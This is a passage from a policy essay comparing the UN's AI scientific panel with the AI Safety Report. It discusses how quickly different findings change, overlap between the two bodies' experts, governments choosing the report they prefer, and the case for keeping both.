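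Findings about industries and institutions last much longer. According to the UN panel, one company or another has at least 80% of the world market at each of several steps in making advanced AI chips, including design and production. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Such facts can change, but rarely within a few months. Adopting a new technology is also slow. Factories had electricity for decades before their productivity clearly rose, because their owners first had to redesign them around electric motors.

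Faster reports would not help with some questions, because the research is slow. Bengio told the General Assembly that studies of AI's effects take months or years to carry out and publish, while companies release the technology without waiting for them. If a panel reported every month on how AI affects schoolchildren, each report would mostly repeat the last.

This supports dividing the work by how quickly each subject changes. A small group could revise the findings on capabilities every few months, while a larger body could take several years over market concentration, access and the effects on work. Governments' interests also differ most on these slower subjects, so their approval of the findings would matter more and be harder to get.

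### The case against two reports

The two existing reports overlap instead of dividing the work this way. Both come out about once a year, with shorter publications in between, and both cover the risks of advanced AI. Two expert reports are therefore funded, but the slow, government-approved one that was half of the original proposal still does not exist.

The duplication takes up the time of people who are already scarce. Five of the UN panel's 40 members, including Bengio, are on the author list that Bommasani cites for the first full AI Safety Report. A small government also has to find someone to read both bodies' reports. At the June meeting, the Group of 77 and China asked the UN panel to avoid duplicating other UN initiatives, and Brazil warned against fragmentation.

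Agreement between the reports is also less informative because they share experts. Both rely on the same research into task length, and Bengio has a leading role in both. A reader who thinks Bengio overestimates the danger would give the two warnings little more weight than one.

Where the reports differ, governments can choose the one they like, as they once did with competing ozone forecasts. A government opposed to new rules can quote the AI Safety Report on the limits of today's systems, while one in favour can quote the UN panel on the growing risk of losing control. Bommasani adds that parallel work is usually harmless when researchers are gathering evidence but can be harmful when they are trying to reach a common view.

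One good argument for keeping both bodies is that governments would still have one if the other lost its funding or mandate. Another is that the AI Safety Report is not bound by the UN panel's ban on military subjects, so it can cover the evidence on cyberattacks by states more fully than the panel can.

The two bodies also reach their conclusions differently. The UN panel's other co-chair, Maria Ressa, told the General Assembly that agreement among 40 scientists pulls a text towards the centre, so its report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The AI Safety Report's chair can keep a sentence that some advisers reject. The UN report could therefore give governments the minimum that experts from rival countries accept, and the AI Safety Report could give them a bolder judgement of the same evidence. For that to work, somebody other than Bengio would probably have to lead one of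 them, and each would have to state where it differs from the other and why.
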